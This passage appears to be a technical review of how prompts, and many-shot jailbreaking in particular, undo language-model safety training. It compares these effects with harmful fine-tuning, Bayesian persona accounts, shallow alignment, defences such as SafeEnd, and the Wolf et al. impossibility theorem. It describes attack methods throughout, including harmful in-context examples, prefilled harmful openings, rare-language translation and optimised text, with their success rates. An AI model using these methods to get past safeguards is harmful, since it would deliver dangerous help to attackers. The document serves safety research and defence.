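Prompts and weight changes can be compared by counting the bits each can hold. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so a 100-token prompt holds at most about 1,660 bits. A rank-one change to a 4096 by 4096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers to specify. At 16 bits each, that is 131,072 bits, the most that about 7,900 tokens of text could hold.

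This one weight change therefore has far more possible settings than there are 100-token prompts. If every setting made the model behave differently, almost none of those behaviours would have a matching prompt of that length. Petrov and colleagues make a similar count for the simplest case, where the prompt, the question and the answer are each one token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V prompts but V to the power V ways of assigning answers to questions.

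Yu and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to long answers. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens. If the model always picks its most likely next token, each prompt leads to one answer to a given question, so these prompts can produce at most about one in 10⁵⁰⁰ of those answers.

Despite these counts, a prompt may still be able to override safety training. Nearly all of the answers that prompts can't produce are gibberish, and nearly all of the weight changes that prompts can't match have nothing to do with safety. Many different weight changes also have the same effect on behaviour, so the number of bits overstates how many behaviours they can produce. And a long enough prompt can carry more bits than one of these rank-one changes. A context of a million tokens can carry 16.6 million bits, the same amount as 127 of them.

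Removing a safeguard may also take very little information. The harmful knowledge is usually in the model already, so the prompt only has to change whether the model uses it, which in principle takes one bit. An attacker doesn't need to reproduce any particular weight change, because any prompt that gets a harmful answer will do.

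## Whether harmful examples in a prompt act like harmful fine-tuning

Many-shot prompting puts dozens or hundreds of example exchanges into the context before the real question. If the examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests, the model becomes more likely to comply with the final one. The same exchanges could serve as fine-tuning data, so this attack is a good test of whether prompts and weight changes undo safety training in the same way. If they do, safety training that withstands harmful fine-tuning should also give some protection against harmful examples in a prompt.

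### A power law in the number of examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on five models, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. For several kinds of harmful request, five harmful examples in the prompt had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about malign traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples led all five models to give the harmful answers.

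The average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely, followed a power law in the number of examples n:

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C n^(−α) + K.

C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly further examples make the answer more likely, and K is a floor. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope of −α and an intercept determined by C.

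Anil and colleagues tracked this line during safety training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, so harmful answers started out less likely, but neither reduced α. Training on attacks with up to ten examples gave the same result. Such training makes an attacker use more examples but doesn't prevent the attack from eventually succeeding. If K is zero and α is 0.5, doubling C means an attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. That could be enough to protect a model with a short context, but contexts have grown much longer.

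With enough targeted training, harmless examples in the prompt stopped making harmless answers more likely, because the model already gave those answers without examples. Harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely.

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on tasks unrelated to safety, such as trivia and common-sense reasoning. They suspect that the attack relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, blocking it could also damage a model's ability to learn from useful examples. The power law isn't enough to identify those mechanisms, because they derived similar laws from two different simplified models of attention.

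### Where newer models stand

Developers publish safety results for new models in reports called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports better robustness to misuse, with minor regressions when someone other than the model writes the first words of its answer or supplies a harmful system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model behaves similarly to Opus 4.8 over several turns of conversation. These results are only indirect evidence about many-shot prompting, since the tests cover other kinds of misuse.

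*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, but more got through than the overall averages suggest. Robustness also varies widely by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. So a model can look robust in a system card because its developer invested heavily in a few categories.

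*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests on models that accept images as well as text. The table shows the attack's success rate when the examples were text.

| Harmful examples in the context | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.5% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 29.2% | 37.6% |
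| 8 | 53.1% | 35.7% | 40.1% |
| 12 | 61.7% | 46.9% | 50.5% |

The examples in this attack also contained small distortions to strengthen it, so plain examples would probably produce lower rates. But harmful examples still weakened safeguards in models from 2026, and a dozen were enough for a large effect.

### Harmful examples as implicit fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue that a prompt full of harmful examples amounts to temporary fine-tuning on those examples. They first plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for harmful and harmless prompts along the two directions in which those activations varied most. The harmful and harmless prompts occupied different regions of the plot.

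They then placed a fixed harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples and recorded the activations at the final token. With one example, the activations stayed in the harmful region, and the models refused. Each increase in the number of examples moved the activations further towards the harmless region, and with 16 they were entirely on the harmless side. The drift was similar in both models.

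To explain it, Chen and colleagues combine two pieces of mathematics. The first is the sequence of token patches from Dherin and colleagues, in which each new context token adds a rank-one matrix to the MLP's weights. The second is an expansion of the activations after one step of gradient descent. Let Z(x; θ) be the activations for question x in a model with weights θ, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on harmful example i. After a small step of size η on N examples,

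Z(x; θ − (η/N) Σ gᵢ) ≈ Z(x; θ) − (η/N) Σ J(x) gᵢ,

where J(x) describes how the activations respond to small changes in the weights. Every harmful example contributes its own shift, in the direction in which training on it would move the activations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompted model is equivalent to one fine-tuned on the same examples.

The expansion is valid for a model that has taken a gradient step, but neither it nor the token patch shows that reading the examples has the effect of such a step. Dherin and colleagues' patches are gradient steps only on a loss built from the patches themselves, whereas the loss in harmful fine-tuning measures how improbable the harmful answers are under the model. Chen and colleagues assume the link between prompting and fine-tuning that they need to prove.

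The formula also doesn't explain why more examples make the attack stronger. The factor 1/N makes the shift depend on the average gradient, so if every example has roughly the same gradient, 100 examples produce about the same shift as one. The shift grows with N only if the step size η also grows, and the argument doesn't show that it does.

The drift also does not favour fine-tuning over other explanations. Under any account of the attack, we would expect the model's activations to look more like those for requests it answers as it becomes more likely to comply. A more informative test would be to fine-tune the same models on the same 16 examples and check whether the activations move in the same direction. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

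### A defence that needs only one example

If harmful examples act as harmful gradient steps, a safe example might act as a step in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues built a defence called SafeEnd on this idea. After the user's question, it adds one fixed exchange in which someone asks for help getting round security checks and the assistant refuses. The table gives the success rates of many-shot attacks on two standard sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, in that order.

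| Model | No defence | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% / 74.8% | 4.2% / 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% / 43.5% | 3.5% / 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% / 10.1% | 4.5% / 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% / 10.2% | 4.2% / 4.0% |

The number of harmful examples behind these rates is unclear. Chen and colleagues present the rates as results for 32 examples, but elsewhere they attribute Llama's 63.5% to 64 examples and Qwen's 39.5% to 256. The reduction is large either way, and the defence had little effect on ordinary use. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its refusals of harmless requests rose by less than half a percentage point on both tests.

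Chen and colleagues explain the defence as the sum of two shifts in the activations at the harmful question, a harmful one from the examples and a safe one from the refusal. This can't be right, because these models use causal attention, in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The refusal comes after the question, so it can't change the question's activations at any layer, and the drift that Chen and colleagues measured there remains in full.

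The defence must therefore act at later positions, where the answer tokens can attend to the safe exchange as well as to the question and the harmful examples. The most recent reply in the context is now a refusal, so another refusal is a natural continuation.

Other results support this explanation. On HarmBench, attacks on Llama succeeded 58.0% of the time with the safe exchange at the start of the context, 42.5% with it among the harmful examples, and 4.2% with it at the end. If the exchange only added a fixed shift to cancel the others, its position would not matter. SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of two attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation to 0% on all four models, although neither attack relies on a list of harmful examples. Anil and colleagues had found that warnings placed before and after a 205-example prompt cut the attack's success from 61% to 2%, even though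 a warning contains no question and answer for the model to be implicitly trained on. Refusals placed only before the prompt cut success to 54%.

The account also doesn't easily explain why one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that refusals produce unusually large gradients, but they don't measure them. In a safety-trained model, refusals are more likely to produce small gradients, because with the usual loss the error signal for an answer is proportional to one minus its probability. If a model refuses with probability 0.98 and complies with probability 0.02, the signal is 49 times larger for a harmful answer (0.98) than for a refusal (0.02). A refusal in unusual words would produce a larger gradient, but much of it would reflect the wording.

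SafeEnd may still be useful even though its explanation is wrong. The published tests used attacks that weren't designed to defeat it, and Chen and colleagues call for tests against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Examples as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a Bayesian account with no gradient steps. They suppose that a model assigns some probability to a concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, and the rest to its absence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of c by how much better c explains the context than its absence does. In logarithms this becomes a sum, so each example that fits c adds to the log-odds. Steering along the direction for c also adds to them, whatever the context says, which is why Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change to the prior.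 The result is

log [P(c) / (1 − P(c))] = b + γNˢ + am,

where P(c) is the probability after both interventions, b is the prior log-odds, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The numbers γ and a set how much examples and steering count. The power s, typically below one, makes each further example count for less than the one before.

The model tips towards the persona when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

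N* = [−(b + am)/γ]^(1/s).

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and s = 0.5. Without steering, the tipping point is 16 examples. Steering towards the persona with am = 1 lowers it to 9, and steering away from it with am = −2 raises it to 36. Near the tipping point, a few more examples or slightly stronger steering may change behaviour abruptly, because probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B with five datasets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The datasets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They steered the model at different strengths and gave it up to 128 examples, then fitted a, b, γ and s to the results at some strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five datasets,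 and the correlation for the tipping points was 0.97.

These are impressive results for a formula with four fitted numbers, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out data came from the same personas and model, and differed only in steering strength. The formula also describes averages over many questions and applies only within a limited range of strengths. Outside that range, the effect of steering stops rising steadily. In Phi-4-mini, a smaller model, steering had no clear effect. A yes-or-no answer about a persona is also far simpler than a detailed answer to a harmful request.

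The account can explain Anil and colleagues' result. If safety training lowers the prior log-odds b of a harmful persona but leaves γ and s unchanged, harmful behaviour becomes rarer when the prompt contains few examples, but adding examples remains as effective as before. A good fit doesn't prove that the model performs Bayesian inference, because the same formula follows if examples and steering push the activations along one direction and the output depends on the total push. The drift that Chen and colleagues observed could be that push.

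### Two modes, one safe and one harmful

Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning directly to jailbreaks. In their account, a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and safety training makes the harmful mode improbable without removing it. If λ is its prior probability, then after k examples d₁ to d_k,

log-odds of harmful mode = log [λ/(1 − λ)] + Σ log [P(dᵢ | harmful) / P(dᵢ | safe)].

Each probability in the sum is also conditional on the earlier examples. The attack succeeds with probability p_h in the harmful mode and p_s in the safe mode, so the overall success rate lies between p_h and p_s.

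To test for two modes, they collected activations from Qwen3-VL-8B under different contexts and fitted statistical models with one to four clusters. Two clusters gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. But two clusters would also appear if the contexts fell into two groups, so this is weak evidence of two modes in the model.

The success rates support the general idea better than the exact formula. In the formula's simplest version, each harmful example adds the same amount to the log-odds. If we treat the success rate as the probability of the harmful mode, GPT-5.4's log-odds rose by about 1.2 over the first four examples, 0.3 over the next four and 0.5 over the last four. Qwen3-VL-8B's rose by 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4. Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which has diminishing returns, fits the large first increase better, but the success rate can't exceed p_h, which could explain some of the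 slowdown.

Harmless examples worked as counter-evidence to harmful ones. When two of eight text examples were harmful, the attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded 12.2% of the time, close to the 10.8% with no examples. When all eight were harmful, it succeeded 35.7% of the time. Gradient steps from harmless examples could also cancel those from harmful ones, so this result fits both accounts.

Zhang and colleagues also used safe examples as a defence, placing them just before the question. Unlike an exchange placed after the question, these examples can change the question's activations. On Qwen3-VL-8B they reduced the success rate of text attacks from 53.1% to 36.5%, a much smaller drop than SafeEnd achieved on other models and attacks. A version with a harmfulness detector lowered the rate to 24.4%, but some of that improvement comes from filtering, since this version can refuse the riskiest inputs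 outright.

### Personas from context and from fine-tuning

In weird generalisation, which is closely related to emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmless facts about a historical figure takes on that figure's persona, even on unrelated subjects. In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether context alone could have the same effect. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, on topics such as his birthplace and taste in music. Each fact was harmless, and none identified him on its own.

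After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers, and after 15 it did so almost always. The increase followed the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues' formula. The model's alignment scores also fell, from about 92 to 53 on a 100-point scale for five unrelated questions and from about 91 to 74 for a broader set of 38. GPT-4.1 was more resistant, still scoring between 70 and 80 on the five questions after 32 facts.

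Examples in a prompt could also create something like a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. When the prompt mixed tagged facts about Hitler with an equal number of untagged ordinary assistant answers, the model adopted the persona mainly in response to tagged questions. Moving the tags to the ordinary answers reversed this.

So context reproduced two features of fine-tuning, the spread to unrelated subjects and the dependence on a trigger, but not others. Three datasets from the original study of weird generalisation, about German cities, Israeli dishes and names of birds, caused essentially no change of persona with up to 90 facts in the context. Berczi and colleagues suggest that context can select a persona only if the model learned a coherent version of it in pretraining. Their suggestion fits the Bayesian account, in which examples change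 the odds of existing concepts, better than the view that reading examples amounts to training on them.

Anil and colleagues found a similar limit in many-shot attacks. Examples about discrimination alone didn't make Claude 2.0 comply with requests involving deception, but examples on a broad mix of subjects did, even when none involved deception.

Berczi and colleagues also tried to undo fine-tuning with examples in the prompt. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler and then gave it ordinary assistant answers as counter-examples. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the counter-examples restored 68% of the lost alignment score. After five passes, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the counter-examples restored only 14% of the lost score.

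Berczi and colleagues interpret this as fine-tuning shifting the prior while context adds evidence on the same scale. The numbers are compatible with that. In log-odds, 71% is about 0.9 and 99% is about 4.6, so returning to even odds should take roughly five times as much counter-evidence. But after one or two passes, the first four to eight counter-examples made the persona more common, which a formula that counts only the content of the answers can't capture. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and triggered the persona before the content could counteract it.

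In a model fine-tuned to show the persona only when a trigger tag was present, tagged counter-examples reduced it from 60% to 0%. Untagged ones did not reduce it. The rate with them was 72%, but with about 100 answers per setting, the rise from 60% could be chance. This suggests that evidence in one kind of context may not carry over to another, so a defence that adds safe examples in its own standard format could miss a backdoor.

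How far the effects of fine-tuning spread depends on more than the examples. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that it depends on how the persona evoked by the training context compares with the model's default persona. It also cites work in which a prompt describing an unwanted trait during training made that trait less common elsewhere. Two fine-tuning runs on the same answers can therefore generalise differently, so there is no single fine-tuning effect to compare a prompt's effect with.

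### Observations that would separate the accounts

Many of the results fit both accounts, since each predicts that harmful examples push a model towards compliance and safe ones push it back. The most direct test would be to fine-tune a model on a set of harmful examples, put the same examples in the original model's context, and compare how each changes the activations for a new harmful question. If prompting is implicit fine-tuning, the two shifts should point in similar directions, and replacing the examples should change both in the same way. On the Bayesian account, the activations should shift towards a shared harmful concept, largely regardless of which harmful examples are used. The comparison needs controls with harmless examples and an untrained network, because Deutch and colleagues found that similarity scores can be high without any learning.

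Another test is to compare how prompting and fine-tuning behave with many examples. Suppose gradient descent adjusts a single number, the log-odds of a harmful answer, and every example is harmful. Each step is proportional to the remaining error, so the steps shrink as the answer becomes likely. The negative log-probability then falls roughly as 1/(ηN), a power law. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, it eventually falls faster than any power law. With b = −4, γ = 1, s = 0.5 and no steering, it is 0.69 after 16 examples, 0.018 after 64 and 0.000006 after 256. Quadrupling the number of examples divides it first by about 38 and then by about 3,000, whereas a power law with no floor would divide it by the same factor each time.

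Anil and colleagues' power laws are therefore evidence against the two-concept formula if they still hold when harmful answers are nearly certain. They wouldn't rule out Bayesian inference in general, because the ideal coin predictor described earlier, which allows for every possible bias, also comes close to a power law. It gives tails a probability of 1/(N + 2) after N heads in a row.

Changing the order of the examples would test the simplest version of each account. Chen and colleagues' expansion adds up gradients and Bigelow and colleagues' formula counts examples, so order has no effect in either. Order does matter in gradient descent on one example at a time, but Shen and colleagues found that in-context learning is more sensitive to it. The strong effect of SafeEnd's position also suggests that both accounts need a term for how recent an example is.

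Researchers could also compare how far the harm spreads. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models showed a persona on questions like their training data and on other questions. After a transformation that stretches percentages near 0 and 100, the two rates often fell on a straight line across training runs. For an unsafe persona, the line was steeper when training changed only earlier layers, meaning the persona spread more readily to other questions. Researchers could plot models given the same examples in context on the same graph. If these models fell on a different line from the fine-tuned ones, prompts and fine-tuning that were equally harmful on familiar questions would cause different amounts of harm on others.

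## What safety training changes, and whether context can always reverse it

Prompts and fine-tuning can both undo safety training, whether or not they work in the same way. This is partly because safety training changes a model less than its effect on behaviour suggests.

### A small change that acts on harmful requests

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied this change in small transformers that learned an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with something to apply it to, because often neither is harmful alone. Designing a bicycle and describing the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. The researchers trained the models to follow instructions, then to answer unsafe combinations with a "null" token to represent a refusal. They compared three training methods and repeated some of the measurements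 on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

Let W be the first matrix of an MLP before safety training, and W + ΔW the same matrix afterwards. For an input x, the new product is

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx.

In the last two blocks, ΔW had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. Its output also pointed mostly in directions that W itself hardly produces. Unsafe inputs therefore formed a separate cluster, which the rest of the model could turn into refusals.

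In two dimensions, let W = [[1, 1], [0, 0]], and let the vector (1, 0) represent a safe request and (0, 1) an unsafe one. Before safety training, W maps both requests to (1, 0). Safety training adds ΔW = [[0, 0], [0, 3]], so the safe request still maps to (1, 0), but the unsafe one now maps to (1, 3).

An unsafe request can get past safety training if its vector hardly overlaps with the inputs that ΔW acts on. Suppose different wording or added context changes the vector to (0.9, 0.1). The product is then (1, 0.3), much closer to that of the safe request. Jain and colleagues found this pattern in successful jailbreaks. The activations resembled those of safe inputs, more closely for stronger attacks, and ΔW had little effect on them.

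A jailbreak therefore only has to move one request to where ΔW has little effect. It doesn't have to imitate subtracting ΔW, which would remove the safeguard for every request.

Some of the evidence that ΔW, the weight change from safety training, produces refusals is causal. When Jain and colleagues enlarged the ΔW from the weakest training method, the model resisted more jailbreaks and performed as well as before on safe inputs. The explanation of how jailbreaks avoid the effect of ΔW is less certain, because it rests on a correlation found mostly in small models.

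### The first words of an answer

Safety training also affects some parts of an answer more than others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained and pretrained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

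The opening words of a refusal strongly influence what follows, even in a model without safety training. The pretrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can thus make a model look safe just by making such openings likely.

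Fine-tuning attacks exploit the same weakness. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples, its probabilities changed most at the first few tokens of its answers. Six gradient steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. A prompt and a weight change can therefore both defeat a safeguard by changing how the answer begins, even if their other effects differ.

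Qi and colleagues attribute the weakness to the training data, because people rarely write examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal gets no feedback on other openings.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a further explanation. Once a refusal has begun, even a pretrained model continues it confidently, so training has little left to correct. They prove that if the pretrained model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that point is smaller than

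C√(2ε),

where C limits how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.14C. But Lyu and colleagues treat probabilities of around 0.5 as high in real text, and at 0.5 the bound is C, which would hold for any predictions. Their measurements support the general tendency but not the near-certainty that the theorem needs. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason, that early tokens influence the loss on every later token and so receive more of the training signal.

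Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests so that safety training would affect more than the start of an answer. In half of the training cases, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then changed to a refusal. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this fine-tuning.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
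| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break it. A separate method limited how far fine-tuning could shift the model's predictions for the first five tokens of its answers, and reduced the rate of harmful answers after such an attack from 88.9% to 4.6%. Only the party running the fine-tuning can impose that limit, so the method suits a company's fine-tuning service but not a downloaded model.

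Later methods extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard preference training, and 2.7 times as much between tokens 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before its reply, which spreads that effect over the assessment. Overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe, so a user who can edit the model's output may be able to undo the safeguard.

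Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested models with much longer harmful openings. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on each of four test sets, compared with 47% to 61% when it had the deeper training of Qi and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper training only moves the point of failure. Lyu and colleagues found that safeguards can fail even after a long refusal, so the length of a refusal is not a reliable measure of safety either.

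A model's activations can still contain a sign of harm while it is giving a harmful answer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted special marker tokens at intervals and trained a linear classifier on the activations at those tokens. The classifier separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, although the two had been hard to tell apart right after the prompt. A jailbreak may therefore make a request resemble a safe one at first, as Jain and colleagues found, while the harm becomes recognisable as the answer goes on.

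Shallow refusals don't mean that everything safety training does is shallow. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes truly deep safety training as an open challenge.

### How much fine-tuning contributes to an answer

If jailbreaks avoid the changes that safety training made, fine-tuning should contribute less to the model's computation during an attack. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, propose a way to measure this. They run the fine-tuned model and give each layer's input to the same layer of the pretrained model as well. For an input x, the fine-tuned layer's output is then

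f_FT(x) = f_PT(x) + [f_FT(x) − f_PT(x)].

The pretrained layer's output, f_PT(x), is the pretraining part, and the bracket is the fine-tuning part. Adding up each part over all layers, at the last token of the prompt, gives two vectors, P and F. The tuning contribution is

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖),

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If P = (3, 1) and F = (1, 0), TuCo is 1/5.

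The split is exact for any two models of the same shape, because it only subtracts one output from another. Like the token patch, it would exist even if the two parts had no separate roles. The fine-tuning part also includes everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, such as following instructions and holding a conversation.

Nuti and colleagues tested three attacks on open models with up to 13 billion parameters: optimised text, translation into languages that are rare online, and many-shot prompting. All three generally lowered TuCo. With optimised text, a randomly chosen plain request had a higher TuCo than an attacked one at least 78% of the time in four of five models. In Llama 2 13B, TuCo was highest for English requests, followed by Japanese, Hungarian, and then Swahili and Malayalam. In Gemma 7B, however, it was usually lower for Japanese requests than for Swahili and Malayalam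 ones. TuCo also fell as many-shot prompts grew longer, though only up to 13 examples in Llama 3 8B.

TuCo was also lower for prompts that got past the model's refusals than for those that didn't. But in Llama 2 7B, 16.4% of attacked prompts got past refusals, compared with 0.2% of plain harmful ones. Since TuCo separates attacked from plain requests perfectly in that model, the difference may largely reflect whether a prompt contained an attack. Llama 3 8B showed no clear difference, but hardly any attacks on it succeeded.

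These results fit the finding that jailbreaks avoid ΔW, but they don't show that a low TuCo causes a model to comply. Ordinary web text also has a low TuCo, and reading it doesn't disable a model's safeguards. Unusual text may have a low TuCo because it resembles pretraining data more than the conversations used in fine-tuning.

A direct test would enlarge the fine-tuning part during an attack and check whether refusals return. Nuti and colleagues scaled this part by factors from 0.75 to 1.25, which changed models' stated opinions and exam scores, but they didn't test refusals. Jain and colleagues came closer to a direct test by enlarging ΔW, which made a model more resistant.

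### A theorem about long enough prompts

Better training might close these particular gaps. But in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it, some prompt will bring it back.

They describe a model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

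where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the initial weight of P₋. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the bad component as

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

A prompt that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊ therefore shifts the model towards P₋, no matter how small α is, as in the Bayesian accounts of many-shot prompting.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The bad component must stay bad after every prompt, with an average score of at most γ on a scale from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). It must also remain distinguishable from the good one, so that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the log-odds by more than some fixed β on average. For any ε above zero, there is then a prompt after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

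(1/β) (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With log(1/α) = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7 sentences. Making the bad component a million times less likely adds only 2.8 sentences. Training that lowers α can be counterproductive if it also makes the bad component easier to distinguish. In Llama 2 13B, the estimated β was five times as large after safety training as before, but Wolf and colleagues only conjecture that this happens in general.

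In one experiment, Llama 2 13B Chat's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the estimated length. However, the test behaviour was the opposite of agreeableness, which is very different from giving detailed help with a dangerous task. The experiment also had to use a separately fine-tuned model in place of P₋, because nobody knows how to extract such a component from a real model.

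A nonzero probability isn't enough to guarantee that a prompt can elicit a behaviour, although the theorem is often described that way. If a model writes a harmful sentence one time in a thousand, whatever the context, no prompt can make harmful sentences more common. The theorem assumes that a component that stays harmful makes up a fixed share α of the model. In this example, the chance of n harmful sentences in a row is 1 in 1,000ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so there is no such component and the theorem doesn't apply. Real models do respond to context, so this objection limits the theorem without showing that they are safe.

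The assumption of a fixed β also matters. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, each additional example has less effect than the last. With γ = 1 and s = 0.5, overcoming log-odds of −20 takes 400 examples. If training makes the behaviour a further million times less likely, it takes about 1,140. Making harmful behaviour very improbable therefore gives much more protection under this formula than under a fixed β. Wolf and colleagues also cover a case in which β declines with length, and the required prompt then grows faster.

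A finite context could in principle be too short for the prompts that the theorem describes. But with β = 5 and a context of 50,000 sentences, log(1/α) would have to exceed about 250,000 before those prompts became too long to fit. Even then, the model might not be safe, because the formula gives a sufficient length, and a shorter prompt might also work.

The theorem also concerns only the next sentence. A harmful answer useful to an attacker may run to several pages, and the model could start refusing again partway through. Wolf and colleagues say they could extend the result by scoring paragraphs instead of sentences, but α and β would then have different values. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to supply more text.

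### Whether the weakness comes with in-context learning

*The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) argues that the vulnerability comes from in-context learning, which also makes language models useful. It treats in-context learning as a kind of virtual fine-tuning, in which the model constructs an objective from its context and optimises that objective as it runs. Since fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples can remove safeguards, harmful text in a prompt should be able to do the same.

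Millière thinks conflicts between the aims of safety training make this worse. Developers train models to be both helpful and harmless, and a prompt can present a harmful request as a chance to help. Millière concludes that making a model robust without making it much less useful is inherently difficult, and that longer contexts give attackers more opportunities.

The comparison with fine-tuning is the weakest step in the argument because it relies on work by von Oswald, Akyürek, Dai and their colleagues, which doesn't show that language models learn from prompts by gradient descent. But the argument doesn't depend on this comparison. If a model infers its task from the context, as the Bayesian account holds, it can also infer a harmful task.

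It is less clear how much usefulness a robust model must give up. In-context learning doesn't require every behaviour to be equally sensitive to context. A model could learn a translation task from three examples and still need overwhelming evidence before helping with a weapon. The SafeEnd defence greatly reduced many-shot attacks with almost no loss in mathematics performance. Context windows have also grown well beyond those Millière discussed in 2023 (32,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 100,000 for Claude 2), yet the Claude models tested in 2026 resisted most automated attacks. Some attacks still succeeded, so the evidence so far supports the view that the weakness persists, but not that reducing it requires a fixed loss of usefulness.

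Millière also doubts that keeping weights private will prevent misuse, because access to a prompt may be enough. But he overlooks what a company can do outside the model. Wolf and colleagues consider one such measure, in which the system generates n answers and returns the best-behaved. This lengthens the prompt sufficient for an attack by only (log n)/β sentences, which is less than one sentence for n = 100 and β = 5. However, this system has to return an answer even if all n are harmful, whereas a filter can block them all. With a filter, an attack has to get past both the model and the filter, and the theorem doesn't give the length of a prompt that would do so.

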